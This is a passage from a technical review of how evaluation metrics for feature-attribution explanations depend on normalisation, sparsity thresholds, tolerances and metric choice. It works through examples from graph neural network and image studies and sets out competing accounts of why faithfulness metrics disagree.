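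This also shows that normalisation cannot change which method wins if the distance between the limits is the same for every text, or if one method does better on every text. The high values of τ within models suggest that the datasets came close to one of these conditions, but another dataset might not.

An evaluator can instead average first and divide afterwards. In the example, the mean limits are 0 and 0.5, so A scores 0.30/0.5 = 0.60 and B scores 0.325/0.5 = 0.65. This is a ratio of means, whereas the table's last row is a mean of ratios. For a single model, a ratio of means always ranks the methods in the same order as the raw means, because every method has the same divisor. It can still change the ranking of models, because their limits differ.

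A mean of ratios measures how close an explanation comes to the best possible score on a typical text, and it counts every text equally, however strongly the model reacts to it. A ratio of means measures how much of the total achievable fall in output the explanations capture, so texts with the widest gap between limits dominate. A mean of ratios is also unstable when a divisor is close to zero. If the limits are only 0.01 apart, a difference of 0.005 between two methods becomes a difference of 0.5, which can outweigh many ordinary texts. Dividing by the null difference carries the same risk when removing the text hardly changes the model's answer.

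Many metrics have an implicit order for normalising and averaging. Soft-NC takes a ratio for each text, which can exceed 1 when a partly masked text changes the output more than a blank one does. Scores for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, also depend on this order. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, the settings that an evaluator can vary include whether to normalise at all.

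## Thresholds and tolerances in sparsity metrics

An explanation that marks the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score, so evaluators often report sparsity alongside faithfulness. Sparsity measures how few features carry an explanation's importance. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph models, includes a separate sparsity score that rewards shorter explanations. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a loan decision, where customers, data scientists and regulators would all like to know the reasons in simple terms.

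Subhash and colleagues define complexity, the opposite of sparsity, as the mental effort needed to understand an explanation, but they found that the formulas in use measure various notions of size instead. To measure the size of a list of scores, an evaluator has to decide how small a score, or a change in the model's output, must be to count as zero.

### Why a sparse explanation need not be faithful

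Most sparsity metrics use only the attribution scores, without running the model, so an explanation that puts all its importance on one random pixel is as sparse as possible. Conversely, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* that an explanation using every feature may be faithful but too complex to understand.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest explanation has a faithfulness score of zero. Suppose a model checks whether a network of nodes contains a triangle, and the input contains two. One triangle is enough to justify the answer, so the smallest explanation marks only one. But deleting that triangle doesn't change the prediction, because the other remains. The paper's faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, where necessity measures whether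 altering the marked part changes the prediction. Necessity is zero here, so the score is zero, and a faithful explanation would have to mark both triangles.

### Four measures of sparsity

Let aᵢ be the absolute score of feature i, pᵢ its share of the total, and d the number of features.

- The count above a threshold is the number of features with aᵢ > t. With t = 0, it is the number of non-zero scores.
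- The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is G = 1 − 2 × Σ p₍ᵢ₎ (d − i + ½)/d, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest. It is 0 when all features have equal scores and 1 − 1/d when one feature has everything, so higher is sparser. Chalasani and colleagues apply it to attributions.
- Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and lower is sparser. Bhatt and colleagues use it as their definition of complexity.
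- Effective complexity, from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, is the smallest k for which the model's expected error stays below a tolerance ε when the top k features keep their values and all the others vary at random.

Of these metrics, only effective complexity requires running the model, so it also partly measures faithfulness. A ranking that puts an important feature near the bottom needs a larger k to reach the tolerance.

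The other three can be compared on two four-feature explanations, A = (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

| Metric | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features above 0.05 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Features above 0.02 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Non-zero features | 4 | 2 | B |
| Gini index | 0.655 | 0.500 | A |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.43 | 0.69 | A |

Explanation A has one dominant feature and three tiny ones, so whether it counts as sparser than B depends on whether the tiny ones count. A reader who would ignore a score of 0.03 sees A as a one-feature explanation, but a reader who has to check every feature listed would prefer B.

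The Gini index and entropy need no threshold, but they weight small scores differently and can disagree. C = (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) has a Gini index of 0.54, which makes it sparser than B, but an entropy of 0.74, which makes it less sparse. Choosing between the two is therefore another degree of freedom. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) adopts the Gini index, citing Chalasani and colleagues, on the grounds that sparse maps are easier for people to read.

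### Rescaling and regrouping the scores

The number of features above a fixed threshold depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score in A gives (1.80, 0.08, 0.06, 0.06), so all four features exceed 0.05. B still has two features above the threshold, so B becomes the sparser explanation. The units change whenever a method explains a logit instead of a probability.

Some methods have a setting that rescales their scores. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of the model's output while the inputs vary randomly around their real values. A parameter α sets the amount of variation. In a linear model with weights 3, 2 and 1 and features of unit variance, the sizes of the scores are 9α, 4α and α. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore increases the number of features above a threshold of 0.05 from one to three.

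A threshold set as a share of the largest score avoids this problem, as do the Gini index and entropy, because multiplying every score by the same number changes none of them. Squaring the scores does change them. It lowers the entropy of C from 0.74 to 0.13 but leaves B at 0.69, which reverses their entropy ranking. Deletion and insertion scores stay the same because squaring keeps the features in order. VARSHAP and gradient saliency are a real example. In the linear model above, both rank the features identically, but VARSHAP's scores are proportional to the squared weights and have an entropy of 0.83, while gradient saliency returns the weights themselves, with an entropy of 1.01.

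The Gini index also depends on the number of features. Adding 96 irrelevant pixels with zero scores to B raises its Gini index from 0.50 to 0.98 but leaves its entropy unchanged. Chalasani and colleagues had a similar problem with handwritten digits, where most of the image is black and even an ordinary model's attributions are sparse. They therefore reported the change in the Gini index relative to an ordinarily trained model. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the index for Integrated Gradients by 0.06 on the digits, compared with 0.004 for a standard penalty on large weights. These figures compare different models explained by one method, so they do not show which explanation is more faithful.

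In *DocXEval*, a benchmark for models that read documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) note that methods which remove groups of features produce coarser explanations with lower complexity scores than gradient methods, which score every number in the input. Before comparing explanations, they convert them all to scores for whole words and image patches by adding up the scores in each group and scaling down the totals of larger groups. If the smallest group is a one-token word, a four-token word with a total of 0.16 gets 0.04, so it fails a threshold of 0.05 that it would pass under a plain sum.

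### Tolerance in effective complexity

The tolerance ε applies to the model's error, so it is not comparable to a threshold on attribution scores, even if both are set to 0.05. Its meaning depends on how the evaluator measures error. With absolute error on a probability, ε = 0.05 allows an average change of 0.05. With squared error, it allows a typical change of about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. With the negative logarithm of the original class's probability, it requires that probability to stay around 0.95 or higher.

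Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the metric on a formula with six variables, two of which have no effect:

f = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂.

At the point they chose, gradient saliency and gradient times input both had an effective complexity of 3, and Integrated Gradients had 4. They do not state the tolerance. The results for three tolerances are below, assuming the error is squared and each variable varies evenly between 0 and 1.

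| Tolerance ε | Saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With these assumptions, the published result appears only for tolerances between about 0.002 and 0.11. A stricter tolerance makes all three methods tie, and a looser one ranks saliency alone first. Integrated Gradients does badly because it ranks x₀ last of the four active variables, even though leaving x₀ free causes a large error.

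Changing the tolerance can also reverse which of two feature rankings looks simpler. Suppose all inputs to the earlier model f = 0.7 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ are 1 and, for simplicity, features outside the top k are set to 0 instead of varied. As k rises from 1 to 3, the ranking 1, 2, 3 leaves errors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the ranking 3, 1, 2 leaves errors of 0.7, 0 and 0. At ε = 0.5, their effective complexities are 1 and 2, so the ranking 1, 2, 3 looks simpler. At ε = 0.1, they are 3 and 2, so the order reverses.

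Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also used three methods to explain a topic classifier's prediction on one news excerpt. All three gave non-zero scores to 25 words, but the effective complexity was 17 for saliency, 13 for gradient times input and 6 for Integrated Gradients. They then kept each method's effective words and replaced the rest with random ones. For every method, the classifier kept its original answer on 75 to 77% of the altered texts. They take this as confirmation that the six words from Integrated Gradients preserve the prediction as well as the seventeen from saliency, which is reasonable for this excerpt. But the prediction changed about a quarter of the time, so whatever tolerance they used was not strict enough to preserve the answer reliably.

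### Fidelity and sparsity in graph explanations

A graph neural network takes a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and each layer updates every node with information from its neighbours. An explanation is usually a subgraph, the part of the graph that mattered to the output. Two common metrics are Fidelity+, the change in output when the subgraph is removed, and Fidelity−, the change when only the subgraph is kept. They correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency respectively.

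Most methods score every edge, so the evaluator needs a cut-off to get a subgraph. Papers often plot fidelity against sparsity, here the share of edges left out, and compare methods at equal sparsity. These curves can cross abruptly because a graph model may respond only to a complete structure. Suppose a graph has 20 edges, and the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 if the input contains a certain ring of five edges, 0.6 if it contains a certain triangle but not the ring, and 0.1 otherwise. Method P ranks the triangle's edges highest, and method Q the ring's.

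| Edges kept | Sparsity | Fidelity− for P | Fidelity− for Q | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 0.3 | 0.8 | P |
| 5 | 75% | 0.3 | 0.0 | Q |

A paper that reported only one of these sparsity levels would name a winner that the other level contradicts.

Researchers deal with the cut-off in different ways. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024), which studies graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, compares methods under size budgets of 20 on one dataset and 10 on the others, and gives competing methods the same budget or a larger one. Larger subgraphs, like longer rationales, tend to score better on both metrics, so a larger budget favours the competitors. The paper also replaces the usual count of changed predictions with a distance between probability distributions, because the count reaches its maximum too easily.

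On one dataset, *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) avoids choosing a threshold by scaling the edge scores to lie between −1 and 1 and averaging the share of edges above t over all t from 0 to 1. This average equals the mean scaled score when negative scores are counted as zero. If the scaling divides by the largest score, A gets 0.28 and B gets 0.50, where lower is sparser. With that scaling, one unusually large score shrinks all the others and makes the explanation look sparser. The paper also calls the share of edges above t "sparsity", so its figure falls as the share of edges left out rises.

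### How parameters change the verdict on graph explanations

The most detailed study of these settings is by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. They show that seven existing metrics fit one template with two parameters, which are the distance d between the old and new outputs and the distribution of allowed changes to the graph. For an explanation R of a graph G,

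Suf(R) = E[d(f(G), f(G′))], where G′ keeps R and changes the rest,

Nec(R) = E[d(f(G), f(G′))], where G′ changes R and keeps the rest.

A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. Azzolin and colleagues convert both to scores where higher is better and combine them with a harmonic mean. They prove that, for some models and graphs, using a different distribution of changes to the graph can move either Suf or Nec across its entire range.

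Their experiments compare three graph networks that select a subgraph and then predict from it. Each graph in the dataset has a base and an attached motif that determines the class. One version of the test either swaps the unselected part with that of another graph or deletes random edges from it, while the other only deletes edges. The table gives sufficiency on a scale of 0 to 100, with its variation over five random seeds.

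| Test graphs | Model | Swap or delete | Delete only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training graphs | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| With unfamiliar bases | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

Switching tests alters which model ranks first in both halves of the table, but the leads are only two or three points, no more than the variation between seeds, so this is weak evidence that the type of change matters in practice. CIGA's move from a distant third to first with unfamiliar bases is much larger, but it comes from both explaining different graphs and drawing the replacements from those graphs. On a second synthetic dataset, only the change of graphs altered the ranking, and on graphs made from coloured digits, the ranking stayed the same. All of these rankings compare models with built-in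 explanations, not several attribution methods applied to one model.

Azzolin and colleagues argue that common necessity metrics never penalise padding an explanation with irrelevant edges. These metrics either delete the whole explanation or delete each of its edges with a fixed probability. If only one edge matters and the deletion probability is 0.3, the test deletes that edge 30% of the time, whether the explanation contains two edges or two hundred. Deleting a fixed number of edges would penalise padding, because one random deletion removes the important edge half the time in a two-edge explanation and a tenth of the time in a ten-edge one.

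The number of edges a test deletes must not depend on the individual graph. If it is 10% of the graph's edges, a test on a two-edge explanation deletes one edge when the graph has 10 edges and both when it has 20, so the same explanation gets a higher score in the larger graph. Azzolin and colleagues base the number on the average graph size in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the older metric rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34. They found the same pattern when they deleted fewer edges, used a second model, or used a dataset of molecules.

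However, the new metric also penalizes an explanation for including edges that matter, if they matter less than the others in the explanation. This builds a preference for sparsity into a measure of faithfulness. That preference may suit a reader who wants a short explanation, but it can lower the score of an explanation that lists every real cause.

Whether an edge counts as relevant also depends on a tolerance. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of graph networks that never give two different inputs the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the entire graph. Every edge changes the output at least slightly, so every edge is relevant at a tolerance of zero. They conclude that an informative explanation of such a network has to be "faithful enough" rather than perfectly faithful, which leaves the evaluator to decide how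 much is enough.

### Defaults and the reasons for them

Papers justify the form of their sparsity settings more often than the numbers they choose. Azzolin and colleagues used a proof to justify tying the deletion budget to average graph size, and they checked budgets of 3, 5 and 10%. But for their overall faithfulness scores, they cut each explanation at 30, 60 and 90% of the edges and kept the best result. Two models in the same table may therefore have scores from different sparsity levels, and taking the best of three raises noisy scores more than steady ones.

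Even the way software handles ties can act as a hidden setting. Azzolin and colleagues found that when several edges had equal scores, the original routine for picking the top edges sometimes returned the first ones and sometimes the last. In synthetic datasets, the motif's edges usually come last in the file, so the routine could artificially raise or lower the results. They fixed the order of selection and shuffled the edges. The problem is not rare. On two real datasets, both models they examined gave nearly every edge the same score, so a 30% cut-off selects an almost arbitrary subgraph.

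Saifullah and colleagues released their metrics as a software library, torchxai, which includes entropy, effective complexity and the share of feature groups above a threshold. They found moderate to strong agreement among several of their faithfulness and complexity metrics, so the choice of index may matter less on real documents than the example of A and B suggests. They also write that research on document models lacks principled guidelines for choosing baselines, feature groups or ways of combining scores.

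Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing parameters by task, with strict tests for high-stakes uses and looser ones where only minor changes to the input are likely. Shanklin and colleagues ask what would justify such a choice, and their example of loan refusals shows that the application can sometimes determine how many features to test. They examine a procedure, proposed by a US bank, that compares notices of a fixed length. If a notice has room for four reasons, the metric should test the top four features.

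## How far faithfulness metrics disagree, and why

Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when they use the same baseline, output and number of features. Suppose a model computes f = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4c, all inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, so f = 1. Keeping only a leaves an output of 0.6 and keeping only c leaves 0.4, so a metric that scores explanations by the output they preserve ranks a above c. Removing only a leaves the output at 1, because b is still there, while removing only c lowers it to 0.6, so a metric that scores explanations by the drop in output ranks c above a.

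| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0.4 |

Of the two single features, a does better on sufficiency and c on comprehensiveness. Of the two pairs, {a, c} does better on sufficiency and {a, b} on comprehensiveness. These values are exact, so more data would not remove the reversals, which arise because a and b are redundant. In an additive model, the two metrics would have to agree, just as deletion and insertion do.

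Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result for three metrics at once. Their model has four features and outputs 20 on the full input. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here is the average squared error of the attribution scores as predictions of those four drops. The other two metrics test the two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
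|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row predicts exactly how far the output falls when any single feature is removed, yet keeping only its two highest-ranked features retains just 1 of the 20 points. Removing a feature never raises this model's output, so the reversals in ranking do not depend on erratic model behaviour.

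These proofs show that reversals can happen for some model. How often they happen for real models is a matter for experiments.

### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychologists cannot observe a trait directly, but they can check whether different raters agree about it. The paper treats each image as a rater, because a metric ranks the attribution methods separately for each image.

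They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and applied four attribution methods to all 10,000 test images, along with an edge detector that ignores the network. One metric was AOPC, computed over the first 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, in both orders of removal. Another was the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when that pixel alone was replaced. The baseline was either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

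Krippendorff's α measures agreement between rankings:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest α was 0.48, for most-relevant-first removal with the average colour. Leaving out the edge detector, which this test consistently ranked low, reduced it to 0.37. Switching to random colours as well reduced it to 0.13. The single-pixel correlation never got above 0.18.

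These figures compare images under a single metric, so they do not show whether different metrics disagree. A low α means that the method with the best average may not be the best for the next image. This could be due to noise in the metric, or SHAP may really explain some images better than others. The averages themselves were precise because there were so many images.

Other metrics have proved much more consistent. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same test to metrics that don't remove any part of the image. They made mosaics of four photographs, two of which showed the class to be explained, and measured the share of positive importance that fell on those two. With ResNet-50, α for this share was 0.88 on mosaics built around cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With the smaller VGG-11, α stayed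 below 0.6.

Different mosaic metrics still usually ranked the methods differently. B-cos, a type of network designed to produce its own explanations, did well on the share of positive importance. But it produces almost no negative importance scores, so it scored close to 0 on another metric, the share of importance on the other two photographs that is negative. Consistency also doesn't prove faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that marked only one pixel could get a perfect score.

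### Opposite orders of removal

In Tomsett and colleagues' results, the clearest disagreement was between the two orders of removal. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When they removed the least relevant first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) did best, and gradient times input came last.

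An edge detector cannot be faithful to a network it does not use, so at least part of this reversal is a fault in the test. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps give low scores to flat patches of colour, and repainting a flat patch removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, so removing the lowest-scoring pixels first starts with evidence against the class. These two methods did worse than random removal over all images but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. This is probably because the network gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99, which cannot rise much when evidence against the class is removed. Measuring logits or ranking pixels by absolute score might therefore have reduced the reversal.

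Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and present their results as an illustration that metrics can be inconsistent, without claiming that they always are.

### Metrics for tabular data

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three metrics on one artificial and four real tabular datasets. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top k features and averages the size of the change in output. The ablation curve alters features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. A topological metric compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with those from other methods, and gives the most typical set the best score. The paper used these metrics to evaluate three attribution methods, each with four baselines, as well as random scores.

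Barr and colleagues conclude that the metrics show little consensus, but their appendix, which lists the top three candidates for each dataset, shows more agreement. PGI and the ablation curve selected the same three candidates in the same order on all five datasets, though they disagreed further down the rankings. All the disagreement in the top three came from the topological metric. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that this metric has no built-in notion of faithfulness and would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor.

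They also tested the metrics on a logistic regression, whose correct contributions can be calculated. They shuffled the explanations among a growing fraction of the rows, so that more rows had another row's explanation. A good metric's score should worsen steadily as that fraction grows, but only the ablation curve's did. The topological metric barely changed until more than half of the rows were shuffled, and PGI did not change steadily in either direction.

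PGI appears to fail the shuffling test, possibly because it measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the test checks how much each feature contributed. In a linear model, only the weights determine how added noise affects the output. In the earlier linear example, with weights 2 and 1 and the input (1, 3), the contributions are 2 and 3, so the correct explanation ranks feature 2 first. An explanation taken from another row, (3, 1), has contributions of 6 and 1 and ranks feature 1 first. Noise on feature 1 moves the logit twice as far as equal noise on feature 2, so with k = 1 the wrong row's explanation gets the better PGI score.

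### Eleven metrics in one benchmark

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. It covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. On images, LRP Attention ranked first on three of the faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. LIME ranked ninth or lower on all 11.

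Klein and colleagues tested whether different metrics' rankings of an explanation method varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks varied less than random in a large majority of cases for three methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input and two others. These results cover robustness and complexity metrics as well as faithfulness metrics. On faithfulness metrics alone, the ranks of occlusion never varied significantly less than random ranks.

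One cause of disagreement is that a metric can resemble the method it scores. Occlusion, for example, covers patches of the image. It ranked third on a metric that removes patches but 16th on pixel flipping, which Klein and colleagues attribute to the shared mechanism. However, the two metrics also had different settings. On ImageNet, the patch metric replaced ten patches, or about 4% of the image, with random values, whereas pixel flipping blackened 224 pixels at a time. We therefore can't tell from the ranks alone whether the difference came from removing patches instead of pixels, the amount removed, or the replacement values.

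Klein and colleagues adjusted the settings in LATEC when a metric's scores barely distinguished the attribution methods. They did so before computing any rankings, so they could not have been trying to make a particular method win. Still, this procedure favours settings under which methods look different.

LATEC also includes two metrics designed to correct faults in others. ROAD addresses the out-of-distribution problem in pixel flipping, deletion and insertion. Monotonicity correlation addresses weaknesses in metrics that correlate attribution scores with falls in output, by comparing the sizes of the scores with the uncertainty in the model's output. Both correlate negatively with the metrics they were meant to correct. If a correction only removed random error, the old and new metrics would still tend to agree. A negative correlation therefore suggests that at least one of the two is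 systematically biased or that they measure different things, but it cannot show which.

Some of the disagreement is only in the names. In LATEC, "Sufficiency" measures whether inputs with similar attribution maps have the same predicted class, which is a different test from keeping a rationale and removing the rest. Klein and colleagues note that the metric works poorly on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes contains hardly any that share a class.

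### Comparisons from 2026

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) avoids one source of confusion by using the same baseline, the dataset's average colour, for all five faithfulness metrics. It studies variants of Integrated Gradients on six combinations of dataset and classifier. One variant uses a flow model, a type of image generator, to choose the path from the baseline to the image. Another follows a straight line from random noise.

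The metrics still disagreed. The absolute gradient had the worst deletion score of all the methods (0.280, against 0.136 for the flow variant), but its insertion score was slightly better than the flow variant's (0.346 against 0.335). The noise variant beat the flow variant on insertion in all six combinations, but on monotonicity correlation the flow variant won in four and the other two showed no significant difference. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could conclude that the generator helps or that it doesn't, depending on which metric it chose.

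The metrics agreed more about the best method. Kavak and Wachinger's proposed version, which averages over 16 noise baselines, ranked first on four of the five metrics and second on the other. Its baselines may have helped. The noise is centred on mid-grey, close to the average colour that the metrics used, and methods often score better when their baseline matches the metric's.

The amount of agreement also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that turns explanations into a predictor and tests that predictor on new data. The metric's rank correlation with another metric, faithfulness correlation, was 0.63 across the pooled results from all datasets and models, but averaged 0.45 within a single combination of dataset, model and data split. The pooled figure is higher because it also reflects differences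 between datasets and models, so the lower figure is the relevant one for someone choosing among four explanation methods for one model.

Saifullah and colleagues compared metrics for models that read documents and found that sensitivity-n had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with several others. Infidelity and monotonicity had no correlation with the rest.

### Three accounts of the disagreement

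One explanation for the disagreement is that faithfulness is a single quantity and the metrics are noisy or biased measures of it. Better measurement should then make them agree more. The edge detector's success supports this, since no sensible definition would make an edge detector faithful. Further support comes from Rong and colleagues' finding that a less conspicuous filling raised the correlation between the two orders of removal from about 0 to about 0.6.

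It is hard to say what the single quantity is. In the opening example, the Shapley values are 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for c. They rank c above a, as comprehensiveness does, but rank {a, c} above {a, b}, as sufficiency does. Shapley values thus provide a single ranking where the two metrics conflict, but they do so by dividing the joint effect of a and b equally. That division is a decision about how to share credit, which better measurement could not settle.

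A second account is that the metrics test different claims. Sufficiency tests claims such as "a alone is enough for an output of 0.6", while comprehensiveness tests claims such as "the model loses 0.4 without c". Both of these claims are true, and there is no reason to expect metrics that test different kinds of claim to produce the same ranking. For example, Møller and colleagues' method only puts features in order, and the sizes of its scores do not represent falls in output. They therefore chose metrics that test the order rather than metrics that assume a linear relation between scores and falls in output.

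People may also disagree about what faithfulness is. Suppose a second model has the same formula as the one in the opening example, but computes max(a, b) by checking a first and reading b only if a is missing. The two models give the same output on every input made of 0s and 1s, so every metric that uses only outputs on such inputs gives {a} and {b} the same score for both models. Someone who thinks an explanation must reflect the model's internal steps would say that only {a} is faithful to the second model, because the model never read b, while someone who cares only about the model's behaviour would see no difference. More data or a more precise claim about outputs would not settle this dispute.

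### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement comes from different claims. To show this, they split each metric into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the metric runs the model. The assessment is the rule for judging the model's response to each one, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one score. For an explanation e,

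Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with the comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν,

where ℓ is the assessment and A the aggregation. A higher value is better, so they reverse the sign of metrics where lower is better. Six of the eight metrics that they rewrite this way are below.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in output | Mean |
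| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in output, sign reversed | Mean |
| AOPC | The input after each step of removal | Fall in output | Mean |
| PGI | The input with its top features disturbed | Size of the change in output | Mean |
| Infidelity | The input with random alterations | Squared error of the predicted change, sign reversed | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input without random sets of features | Fall in output, paired with the sum of the removed features' scores | Correlation |

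The table shows where two metrics differ. Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. AOPC and PGI both disturb the top features, but a resulting 0.3 rise in the output scores −0.3 under AOPC and +0.3 under PGI. A rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations as the original does, so the rewriting cannot introduce or hide a reversal.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, because each judges an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. The metrics differ in the claim they assess, the inputs it covers and how strictly it must hold. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that one would expect these differences if people agree on the general concept of faithfulness but specify it differently for different uses.

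Their other argument, which does not depend on the table, is that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and an explanation does not come with one. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the marked features or that those features are enough to support it. A list of attribution scores can be read as a set of predicted changes in output, a ranking or a way of selecting the top few features. The phrase "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open which of these to test. The choice has to be based on the explanation's purpose, and Shanklin and colleagues use credit notices to show how it might be made.

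### How well the argument holds up

The shared standard partly results from how Shanklin and colleagues set up the framework. One condition limits the assessment to the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They also exclude metrics such as ROAR, which retrains the model. A metric that traced the model's internal steps could not enter the table, so the table cannot show whether people disagree about the importance of those steps. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metrics and explanations they consider, but within those limits they come close to assuming the agreement on a standard.

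Their case against measurement error is also weaker than it looks. They argue that because each rewritten metric matches the original exactly, the metrics must define different things rather than measure the same thing with different accuracy. But an exact description of a mercury thermometer would refer to the length of a column, and one of an electrical thermometer to the resistance of a wire, yet both instruments measure temperature. A metric's formula does not show whether its designer meant the result as the target or as an indicator of something else.

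Shanklin and colleagues concede part of this point by leaving open whether some choices, including the baseline, belong to the claim or to the procedure for measuring it, depending on the setting and method. For a loan applicant, the baseline can be part of the claim, because explaining a refusal by comparison with a typical approved applicant is different from explaining it by comparison with an ideal one. For a photograph of a dog, few people want to know why the model's output differs from its output for a black rectangle. Black, grey and blur are then three imperfect ways of removing information, and a reversal between them is measurement error.

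Blücher and colleagues measured which choices most affected the output after random removal and found that the filling had the largest effect. If the filling is usually a matter of measurement for images, much of the disagreement between published image metrics could be measurement error, even if Shanklin and colleagues are right about the rest.

The argument that explanations do not determine which claims they make still holds despite these objections, and the redundancy example supports it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both exact in that example, and they conflict because they measure different things. But a metric can also test a reasonable claim badly. Removing the least relevant pixels first fits the framework and tests the claim that the lowest-ranked pixels hardly matter, yet an edge detector scored best on this test. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the three accounts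 can all be partly true. No published comparison shows how much of the disagreement each account explains, because most change the claim and several settings at once.

### What a reversal means for a published ranking

A ranking can reverse because another metric tests a different claim or because a setting changed within one metric. Metric names are not a reliable way to tell these cases apart. Azzolin and colleagues, for example, fitted seven graph metrics into a single template with two parameters, so differences between those metrics became differences in settings. Asking whether the change alters the claim is more useful. Filling the removed parts of a photograph with blur instead of grey usually leaves the claim the same, whereas keeping features instead of removing them changes it.

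Switching to a different metric can have a larger effect than changing a metric's baseline. For each attribution method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated scores across images to see whether two tests agreed about which images the method explained well. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.77 between AOPC with the average colour and AOPC with random colours, but only 0 to 0.34 between AOPC and the single-pixel correlation, both using the average colour. Still, changing the baseline replaced gradient times input with SHAP as the best method on AOPC.

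A single metric can give very different rankings depending on its settings. Stassin and colleagues found that some pairs of baselines gave nearly unrelated pixel-flipping rankings. Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a spam email dataset with 57 features. One baseline ranked first when they perturbed up to 11 features, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that. They note that there is no theory for choosing how many features to perturb.

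If a ranking of explanation methods reverses while the claim being tested stays the same, the ranking is unsettled even for that claim. Suppose method A beats method B on the deletion metric when deleted pixels are replaced with grey but loses when they are blurred, and nobody has a reason to prefer either baseline. The experiment then does not show which method better identifies the features the prediction depends on, and a paper that reports only the grey result overstates its evidence.

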